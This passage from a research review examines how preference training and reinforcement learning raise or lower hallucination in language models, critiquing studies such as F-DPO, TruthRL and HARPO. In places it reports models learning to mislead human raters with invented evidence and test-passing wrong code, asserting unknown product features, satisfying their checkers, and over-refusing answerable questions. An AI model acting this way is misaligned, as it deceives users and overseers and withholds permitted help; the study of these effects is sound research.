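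The factuality-aware version of DPO keeps the pairs chosen for following instructions and adds 3,315 pairs chosen for accuracy. To build the accuracy pairs, the researchers used a checker to compare each claim in the model's answers with retrieved text. They marked the answer with the highest share of correct facts as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the request.

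Together, the two changes raised precision on biographies by 5.6 points compared with ordinary SFT and DPO. Changing only SFT raised it by 4.0 points and changing only DPO by 2.6, so the change to SFT seems to have mattered more here. The factuality-aware model also won 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinary one on AlpacaEval, suggesting it was about as helpful. It tended to give less detail about little-known people. For example, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew with many false claims, while the factuality-aware model wrote a shorter one.

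The factuality-aware model improved, but it still made more than twice as many unsupported claims per biography as the base model. The final test used a checker similar to the one used in training, so some of the improvement may come from learning what such checkers accept.

### Preference pairs with the wrong winner

Preference data can also reward falsehoods directly, when a judge chooses a false answer over a true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a confident statement that Sydney is Australia's capital over the one-word answer "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, tries to correct such pairs.

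They started with about 80,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset with judgements from people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model created more hallucinated answers by inserting errors into correct ones. After balancing the data, the researchers had 45,000 pairs. F-DPO swaps the winner and loser whenever the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. It also changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, to

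L = −ln σ(β(Δ − λ)).

As before, Δ is how much more the model favours the winner than the reference model does. In the main experiments, λ was 100, so the training push on a pair stays strong until Δ approaches 100. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 50, the push is 0.099, compared with 0.0007 in ordinary DPO. A larger Δ can increase confident errors, but the reported tests don't measure how F-DPO affects confidence.

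The researchers applied ordinary DPO and F-DPO to seven models that their developers had already tuned. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share that scored below 5. On the 805 AlpacaEval requests, ordinary DPO raised the rate from 0.110 to 0.150 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.020 to 0.024 for Qwen2-7B. F-DPO lowered the rates to 0.090 and 0.014, respectively.

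The increase for Qwen2-7B is about three more bad answers out of 805, which could easily be chance. For Llama-3.2-1B it is about 32 answers, or 2.4 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. That is reasonable evidence of an increase on AlpacaEval, but on requests held back from the training data, ordinary DPO lowered the same model's rate from 0.432 to 0.400. A consistent pattern across models would be more convincing than either figure. Ordinary DPO raised the rate for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval and five of the seven on the held-out requests, so it usually increased hallucination by this measure.

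The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment with ordinary DPO in which the researchers changed only the winners of the mislabelled pairs. The table shows hallucination rates on the held-out requests for the experiment's five models.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with winners corrected | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
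| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Correcting the winners lowered the rate for all five models. Ordinary DPO had raised the rate for four of them, and the correction returned those four to roughly their original rate or below it. The algorithm was the same, which suggests the increase came from the judges' choices rather than the DPO loss.

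GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models could have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but they also mixed factuality with acceptable behaviour. When a user asked for help hiding divorce arrangements from lawyers and the authorities, an answer scored 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted "illegal and unethical behavior". A refusal to help bypass encryption scored 9. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate partly by refusing more harmful requests.

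F-DPO also didn't improve every model. Gemma-2-2B's rate on the held-out requests rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 3.0% after F-DPO and 2.0% after ordinary DPO.

### A fall in multiple-choice accuracy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, report that models became less truthful after a more traditional form of training. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Each model went through SFT on the preferred answers, then either DPO or reinforcement learning with PPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of SFT.

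The 25% drop in truthfulness is probably a relative change, not a drop of 25 percentage points. The paper also reports a 31% improvement in recognising unethical actions, and gives the underlying figures for that result. The models' average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, a reduction of 17 to 19 percentage points, or about 31% of the original rate. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that scored 28% before training would score 21% afterwards.

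The test was also multiple choice, with four or five options per question, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. Small models may not have scored much above that before fine-tuning. A fall in accuracy could mean that the models knew the facts less well, or that fine-tuning on conversations made them worse at selecting an option.

The F-DPO experiments suggest that a fall in multiple-choice accuracy doesn't have to mean more false statements in conversation. Chaduvula and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with SFT and found that its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 50.0% to 37.1%, a relative decline of about a quarter. When they used only demonstrations labelled as factual, accuracy still fell to 39.3%. Yet in both cases the model's written answers became more similar in wording to the true reference answers, although word overlap is a crude measure of truth.

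By contrast, Lin and colleagues' ordinary and factuality-aware models scored similarly on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions but differed considerably in how many unsupported facts they included in biographies. The 25% fall is therefore weak evidence about what tuned models assert when they write freely.

Another result from Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju fits the evidence on sycophancy better. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped claims about groups of people. The share of claims the models accepted rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly because of SFT. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to go along with users. That would explain the result, but so would a general tendency to answer "yes". Also testing the opposite of each claim would distinguish between the two explanations.

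### Approval without accuracy

Raters can also become worse at spotting errors as a model learns to please them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Raters then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. They approved more answers after RLHF, but the models hadn't improved at the tasks.

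The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, the study's main measure, rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 for programming. Some of the trained models' wrong answers came with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and some of the incorrect programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Adding invented evidence to a wrong answer increases the number of unsupported claims even if the model's accuracy stays the same. It also means approval ratings collected during training can rise while the model's answers become harder to check.

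This result depends on people having limited time and knowledge, but ordinary users often have similar limits, especially when they ask a question because they don't know the answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what models claim with what they appear to believe. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. To measure it, they estimate how likely a model considers a statement to be true, then check whether it asserts the statement to a user. Their index is

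1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that the claims have almost nothing to do with the beliefs.

Liang and colleagues found that RLHF raised the index. In one setting, a model acts as a shopping assistant and may lack information on whether a product has the feature a customer wants. After RLHF, the model was more likely to recommend the product as though it had the feature. They also found more misleading selections of true facts and more claims without evidence. If the belief estimates are sound, the model's statements in such cases no longer reflect the information it has, and tests of recall could miss this problem entirely.

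The index doesn't count false statements, so a model that praised almost every product would score close to 1 even if most of the products were good. Estimating a model's beliefs from its answer probabilities is also difficult after preference training, which can change those probabilities without changing what the model knows.

### When preference training reduces errors

By contrast, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF effectively reduced hallucination, although the effect depended on the subject. Its benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, has 8,770 questions about biomedicine, finance, science, education and general topics. The researchers selected questions on which three answers from ChatGPT differed in meaning, because a model is more likely to hallucinate on these.

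GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each answer and labelled them true, false or unknown. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 92% to 95% of the time. The researchers counted only the false statements as hallucinations, so the measure omits claims that nobody can verify, such as a reference to a book that may not exist. Preference training could reduce clear falsehoods without reducing these claims.

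The purpose of the training may explain much of the disagreement with the other studies. Li, Chen and colleagues tested RLHF as a way to reduce hallucination, alongside methods such as retrieving documents and improving prompts. Judges with that goal have reason to rank the truer answer first, while judges of general helpfulness may choose the more detailed or agreeable one.

Lin and colleagues' experiments show how much this choice matters, because they trained the same fine-tuned model with the same algorithm on different pairs. On the factual requests in AlpacaEval, the model began with 29.0 unsupported and 16.7 supported facts per answer. DPO on pairs chosen for following instructions raised these numbers to 34.6 and 22.9. DPO on pairs chosen only for accuracy lowered unsupported facts to 19.0 and raised supported facts to 17.5. With an automatic judge, the accuracy-only model won 40.8%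 of its comparisons with the model trained to follow instructions.

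## Experiments that reward correct answers and admitted ignorance

Lin and colleagues could raise or lower the number of unsupported facts by changing which answers counted as better. Their result doesn't show whether training for helpfulness itself causes unsupported statements or whether the reward leaves something out. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers helps separate these explanations, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on raters' preferences for detail, warmth or agreement. If false answers still increase under that reward, training for helpfulness can't be the only cause.

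### Two rewards that differ in one number

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. Every prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. A two-way reward gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

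The training algorithm scores each answer in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-way reward is −1 for both, so both score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The three-way reward is 0 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer, so the abstention scores +1 and the wrong answer −1.

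In larger groups, abstaining earns more than the average reward whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but a group with two right answers and five wrong ones still encourages it. The three-way reward therefore acts as a 50% confidence threshold, and the questions that fall below it change with what the model can currently answer.

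The table shows Llama's average results on the four test sets, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No documents supplied** | | | |
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Plain SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| **Retrieved documents supplied** | | | |
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
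| Plain SFT | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, the two-way reward made Llama answer correctly more often, but it added 10 wrong answers per 100 questions because the model stopped abstaining. This reward does not favour pleasant or detailed answers, so a model can learn to assert more falsehoods without any pressure to be helpful. With documents, the same reward reduced Llama's wrong answers, but Qwen's rose from 46.5% to 50.1%.

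On questions asked without documents, changing the reward for abstention from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 43 per 100 and right answers by about 6. After training, Qwen abstained more often, on 68.5% of these questions, and answered 18.6% correctly, down from 22.7% before training.

Plain SFT increased wrong answers for both models, with and without documents. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points with documents, but without them it fell by 7 points for Llama and 1 for Qwen. Wei and colleagues' summary that plain SFT raises both accuracy and hallucination therefore holds only with documents. This was also a harsh form of SFT. Llama solved 83% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before it and only 16% afterwards, perhaps because training on bare answers had taught it to skip the reasoning.

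### How much to pay for "I don't know"

The reward for abstaining can differ from 0. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with several values of a and tested it on CRAG with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
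|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from −1 to 0 removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and fewer than 4 right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers but also 6.1 right ones. About 63% of the answers given up in that second step would have been right, which is consistent with the confidence threshold for answering rising from 50% to 75%. Each row comes from a separate training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the overall pattern matches the arithmetic. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

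It is easy to teach a model to abstain often, but harder to teach it which questions to abstain on. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on demonstrations that replaced the answer with "I don't know" for any question it had failed in all 256 attempts. Without documents, this version abstained on 46.6% of the test questions, almost as often as the version trained with the three-way reward. But it got 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong, while the three-way version got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. On GSM8K, the version trained on demonstrations abstained on 91% of the problems, although the original model could solve most of them. The three-way version abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

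The reward also depends on an accurate grader. A grader that misses false claims encourages invention, but too much abstention can result if it rejects correct answers. When a string-matching rule replaced the language model that had judged the answers during training, Llama learned to abstain on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because string matching rejects correct answers with unexpected wording and so rarely rewards answering.

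### Mathematics problems with no answer

Many developers train models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way on about 40,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1% after training, even though the prompt invited them to say "I don't know".

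In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the integers began with 1, which makes the erased number 7. With that condition removed, a trained model answered 37, which is possible, but 7 still fits too. The model's answer depends on its unsupported assumption that there were 18 integers.

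As a remedy, Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to them. Three of the four models then declined to answer 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. They also declined to answer 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, though the training had covered only mathematics. The smallest model barely changed until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one small set.

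The reward doesn't quite support Shi, Zhao and Song's conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. When a solvable problem is too hard for the model, only a guess can earn a point, so the training teaches the model to identify problems that have no answer rather than problems it can't solve. The tests also included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable ones might have declined many ordinary ones too. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the rewritten problems and found that about 13% were not proper unanswerable problems, so some of the training probably rewarded needless refusals.

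### False claims inside rewarded reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their skill from training that rewards correct final answers. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six of them with ordinary assistants, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more on three benchmarks. They attribute this to the reward, but the models also differed in other ways. Four of the six reasoning models had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on text from DeepSeek-R1, so unfamiliar facts in that text could also be a cause. In addition, one of the benchmarks asks the model to judge which of two answers is correct, so its mistakes there aren't claims it generated.

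Their theory doesn't settle whether a reward of 1 or 0 makes models invent more. They prove that a model which always gives the same wrong answer gets no learning signal from this reward, which explains how an error could survive training but not why training would create one. They also argue that the learning signal varies enormously when right answers are rare. But by their formula, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer, and p(1 − p) is only about 0.01 at p = 1%, compared with 0.25 at p = 50%. When right answers are rare, the variance is large only relative to the average signal, which is a reason to expect slow learning rather than more invention.

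Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested a more specific mechanism. A model thinking about the world's highest mountain might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correct itself and give the right answer. Because the reward depends only on the answer, training makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

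They trained six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of stories and articles. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false claims from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one of four options. The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved at nine points in training. For a false claim h, the *memorisation score* is

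m(h) = average recall after the update − recall just before it,

where recall is 1 if the model chooses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. If the last copy before the update doesn't choose the claim and four of the five later copies do, the score is 0.8.

The average score was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims from questions that the models never trained on. The models memorised retracted claims about as strongly as those they had let stand, with differences of at most 0.18 points. Scores were generally higher for harder questions. This may be because the algorithm gives a single right answer in a group of eight about seven times as much credit as it gives each right answer when seven of the eight are right. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the score by only about half a point.

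A rise of 5 points is modest, but false claims were common, appearing in between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning. The comparison with questions the model wasn't trained on rules out a general drift in its behavior, but doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of repeated practice on the same question.

A larger problem is that a multiple-choice question doesn't measure what a model asserts freely. The options don't seem to include the true answer, because when Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of them with "None of the above", they counted that as the correct choice. In the original version, a model that can correctly say where Everest is must still choose a false location, and it might pick Arizona only because it has written it before. When someone asks where Everest is, the model may still be far more likely to give the true location. Atmakuru and Goyal accept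 that choosing a false claim doesn't mean the model would produce it in free text.

The share of questions on which models chose "None of the above" fell by an average of 7.23 points after the update. The paper calls this a fall in abstention, but choosing that option means rejecting the listed claims, not admitting ignorance. The probability of the false claim given the original question also rose sharply, with no comparable rise for untrained questions. This measure is closer to free writing, but a probability can rise tenfold and still be tiny. Asking the questions without options and counting how often the false claim appears would show whether models repeat the memorised claims to users.

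Li and Ng propose a reward that could address the problem. A language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. If a sentence in a successful answer contradicts the evidence, the algorithm reverses the credit for that sentence. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning. But Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a penalty for every false statement could discourage models from proposing and rejecting ideas, which helps them solve hard problems.

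### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

A model can avoid errors in a long answer by leaving out doubtful details, so the reward has to depend on more than whether the model was right, wrong or abstained. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) begins with another comparison of reasoning models and ordinary assistants. Averaged over six sets of prompts, DeepSeek-R1's claims had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and R1 also gave fewer supported claims. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B, but its precision was 13 points lower. As with Li and Ng's pairs, the models differ in more than the rewards used to train them.

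The researchers' own training experiment is more informative. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

R = F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search supports. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and general quality, which includes relevance. The first term is close to precision, but adding 1 to the denominator penalises very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 on this term, and an answer with ten scores 0.91.

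The table shows averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the original model that the trained model won, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
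| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding facts alone can make a model less useful without making it less truthful. The version trained only for precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. It had learned to pad its answers with true but marginal statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes replied that few details were available, then gave correct facts about immigration law.

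Adding the judge's preference corrected this. The new model won more than half of its comparisons with the original and made about half as many unsupported claims. Training can therefore reward answers that a judge finds helpful and still reduce unsupported claims, as long as the reward also checks the claims. An earlier model, trained with DPO on pairs chosen for precision and matched for length, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of its comparisons.

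The source of the extra supported claims is less clear. A few thousand training prompts are unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. The reasoning step may have helped the model recall facts it already had, or the model may have learned to prefer general statements that are easy to confirm. As with F-DPO, the training and the test relied on similar checks. Chen and colleagues used a different language model for each, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned to satisfy one checker, but no human verified the claims.

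### A limit that moves with the reward

Users could also decide how much detail to risk. Gong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to write biographies at a requested level of confidence, using 3,302 examples made from its own answers. They split each biography into claims and had the model rate how likely each was to be true. They then removed the least certain claims, much as in UNIT-cut, until the share of supported claims reached the target.

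After training, the average share of supported facts rose with the percentage requested, which it hadn't done consistently before. When the prompt asked for 100% confidence, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only supported facts, compared with none before training. At a target of 80%, the share of biographies that met the target rose only from 14.8% to 18.7%. Oddly, the trained model met the strictest target most often, perhaps because it had learned to write a few safe sentences when asked for 100% rather than to follow the number closely.

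Plotting the share of supported facts against the total number of facts gives a curve for each method. If two methods have the same share of supported facts, the one that states more facts also states more supported ones. The trained model's curve lay slightly outside that of the model that had only received the instruction, though Gong and colleagues say the gap isn't large. Training therefore mostly gave the model better control over the tradeoff between the number of facts and the share supported. This fits the training examples, which only removed facts and never added true ones.

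For short answers, the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones depends on how well a model can tell which of its answers are right. A model that could do this perfectly would lose nothing by abstaining on the rest. In the CRAG experiments, Llama could do it well enough to avoid 20 wrong answers while losing fewer than 4 right ones, an ability that had been hidden by a reward that treated abstentions as errors. Further caution then removed more right answers than wrong ones. The reward determines how cautious the model is, and the comparison with "I don't know" demonstrations suggests that a better training method can also improve the trade-off.

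Every reward that Chen and colleagues tried led to long answers with more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than the original model's, so that model had plenty of room to improve on both. But there was still a trade-off among the trained models. Adding a heavy weight on detail to the reward for precision and relevance produced about 15 more supported claims and 6 more unsupported ones per answer, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers less often.

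## Experiments that train for creative writing

Stories need invented people and events, so training that rewards creative writing also rewards statements that no source supports. Mohsin and colleagues posit a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and assert that models optimised for storytelling make more factual errors. Few experiments test this directly, because researchers usually judge creativity training by the stories it produces.

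In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), researchers gave models a false statement, such as a conspiracy theory, and asked for a story in which it was true. Zephyr did so, though in all its stories people disbelieved the statement until someone proved it. ChatGPT often mentioned the statement without developing it. The task required asserting the falsehood, so a count of false sentences would have penalised Zephyr, which did the task better. To find out whether creativity training causes unsupported statements, researchers have to test the trained model on a task that doesn't call for invention, such as summarising a document.

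### Rewards for writing and for faithfulness

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model that its developer had already tuned. One copy trained on 3,000 creative-writing requests, with a reward based only on how a judge model compared its writing with a reference answer. Another trained on 2,217 summarisation tasks and 1,452 questions, with a reward for leaving out anything the supplied text didn't support. Two more copies trained on both kinds of data with both rewards, combined in different ways.

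The researchers then had each copy summarise 831 new documents and answer 2,556 questions using supplied documents. The table shows the share of responses in which the judge found unsupported text, and the scores on creative-writing requests and difficult general requests.

| Reward | Unsupported summaries | Unsupported answers | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
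| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The copy trained with the writing reward hadn't trained on any summaries, yet the number of its summaries with unsupported text rose from 61 to 202. This is the most direct evidence that training for creative writing can affect a task that calls for no invention. The change is much too large to be explained by which documents were in the test. But Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another run.

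Unsupported answers to the document questions fell from 84 to 68, which could easily be chance. The writing reward made summaries worse but left these answers about as reliable as before, possibly because a specific question leaves less room for embellishment than a summary does.

### Longer summaries and an imperfect judge

The summaries from the writing-only copy kept getting longer during training. A summary counts as unsupported if the judge finds even one unsupported passage, so longer summaries are more likely to fail. If each claim had stayed as reliable as before, the summaries would need about 3.7 times as many claims to explain the whole increase in unsupported summaries. Yu and colleagues don't report errors per claim or compare summaries of equal length, so the model may have invented a larger share of its claims or may just have written more.

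The judge behind the writing reward had also learned to compare answers for helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and completeness, not just creativity. Lin and colleagues had already found that training with an ordinary reward for following instructions adds unsupported facts, and the same could have happened here. A neutral control would have used the same 3,000 requests with a reward for plain, useful writing.

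The judge was itself a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained on human labels from RAGTruth. On a separate set of human-labelled summaries, it flagged only 61% of those with unsupported text, and 81% of the summaries it flagged did contain unsupported text. The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final summaries, so the rate of 0.72% for the faithfulness-only copy is probably too low.

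This problem matters less for the increase under the writing reward. That copy never received the faithfulness reward, so its training did not reward it for errors that the judge missed. The judge could still have raised false alarms over its more colourful style, for instance by counting a figure of speech as an unsupported claim. Having people check a few dozen summaries from each copy would have helped to rule this out.

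The judge learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the same benchmark that supplies the creative-writing test. Some of the rise in the writing score from 16.95 to 43.35 may therefore reflect what the judge had learned about that benchmark rather than better writing in general.

### Rewarding writing only when the judge finds no fault

The faithfulness reward in these experiments is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported passage. Otherwise it is minus the share of the text that is unsupported. HARPO adds the writing reward only in the first case:

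R = 1 + W if the judge finds nothing unsupported, and R = −u otherwise,

where W is the writing reward and u is the unsupported share. The simpler method scales W to lie between 0 and 1 and averages it with the faithfulness reward.

Suppose one summary is dull but fully supported (W = 0), and another is beautifully written (W = 1) but 2% of its text is unsupported. Averaging gives them 0.50 and 0.49, so in a group with other answers the training algorithm would treat them almost alike. HARPO gives them 1 and −0.02. Both methods always rank a clean answer above a flagged one, but with averaging the gap can be tiny. If the judge flags every answer in a group, averaging still favours the better writing, whereas HARPO favours the answer with the least unsupported text.

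HARPO produced fewer unsupported summaries than averaging did (1.08% compared with 3.73%) and scored much higher on general requests, but it did slightly worse on document questions and creative writing. It improved the original model on all four measures, and did the same for four other Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, unsupported summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56% while the writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. So a model can become better at creative writing and more faithful to documents at the same time, at least according to this judge.

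### The order of training

It is less clear that the conditional reward caused the improvement, because HARPO also controls the order of the training data. Creative-writing requests make up 95% of the data at the start, about 69% halfway through and 5% at the end. Yu and colleagues compared this order with its reverse and with a random mixture.

| Order | Unsupported summaries | Unsupported answers | Creative writing |
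|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 |
| Writing first, faithfulness later | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 |
| Random mixture | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65 |
| Faithfulness first, writing later | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30 |

With the data in random order, HARPO's reward did no better on summaries than averaging. Yu and colleagues say their comparison with averaging is between complete training configurations. If the averaging run also used a random order, HARPO's advantage on summaries could come entirely from the order of the data.

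After training in the reverse order, with creative writing last, the model wrote more unsupported summaries than it had before any of this training, even though the training included the same faithfulness tasks. The creative writing stage seems to have undone the earlier gain. The conditional reward didn't prevent this, perhaps because a short story has no source document to check it against. The description of the method also doesn't specify what the judge should count as unsupported in a story. Developers who add creative writing as a last stage should therefore retest faithfulness afterwards.

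All these comparisons of rewards and orders used one 4-billion-parameter model and measured only agreement with supplied documents. They leave open whether the writing reward would make the model invent more dates or biographies from memory.

### Creativity training without factual tests

Other experiments on creative writing report side effects, but mostly on different measures. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a writing reward based on 200,000 human-labelled comparisons. With this reward alone, the model's answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. Its score on ComplexBench, a test of following complicated instructions, fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. Its IFEval score fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, a difference of about 15 of 500 prompts that could be due to chance.

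In one example, a doctor asked the model to reply to a patient's thank-you letter and begin with a specific sentence. The model wrote a warm reply but left the sentence out. It failed to follow an instruction but made no unsupported claim.

Liao and colleagues fixed much of the problem by deducting enough points from any answer that breaks a rule to put it below the group's average. In their example, three answers score 19 points in total, and the one that breaks a rule scores 8. Deducting 4 points lowers its score to 4 and the group's average to 5. With this penalty, the model scored 79.0% on ComplexBench and 86.7% on IFEval, and its writing score was higher than with the writing reward alone. The same approach could penalise unsupported claims if a checker could detect them.

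People also rated the content of 200 answers, and the model trained only for writing scored lower than those trained with both rewards. A single rating covered factual accuracy, coherence, depth and relevance, so the result can't show whether the facts got worse.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed the DPO loss to give more weight to creative answers. In the notation used earlier,

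L = −w ln σ(βΔ),

where w is a weighted sum of the preferred answer's scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality. The weight changes how much the model learns from each pair, but human ratings of creativity still decide which answer wins. The surprise score is higher when another language model finds the answer less probable. An obscure truth and an invention can both be improbable, so this score gives no reason to prefer the truth.

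The main tests measured the same four qualities and did not check factual accuracy. Ismayilzada and colleagues informally observed that their models gave unsafe or toxic answers more often, even to requests that didn't call for them. Their training data included responses to tests of malevolent creativity, so this may be another case of creativity training affecting unrelated requests. The observation didn't concern false claims, though.

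A third method trains a tuned model to recover some of the variety of its base model. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used both models to generate 12,000 answers to writing requests. The base model generated words where the next word was uncertain, and the tuned model generated the rest. The researchers marked the base model's passages with special tokens and fine-tuned the tuned model on the marked answers, so that it learned to open and close creative passages itself. Annotators found the retrained model's stories more creative than the original tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

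When a story strays from its prompt, the result isn't a false claim about the world. But in a factual answer, the word the model is uncertain about is often the fact itself, such as a year or a surname. If the model opened creative passages at those points, it could replace a likely answer with a less likely one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by counting how often the special tokens appear in answers to factual questions.

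### Word association at three model sizes

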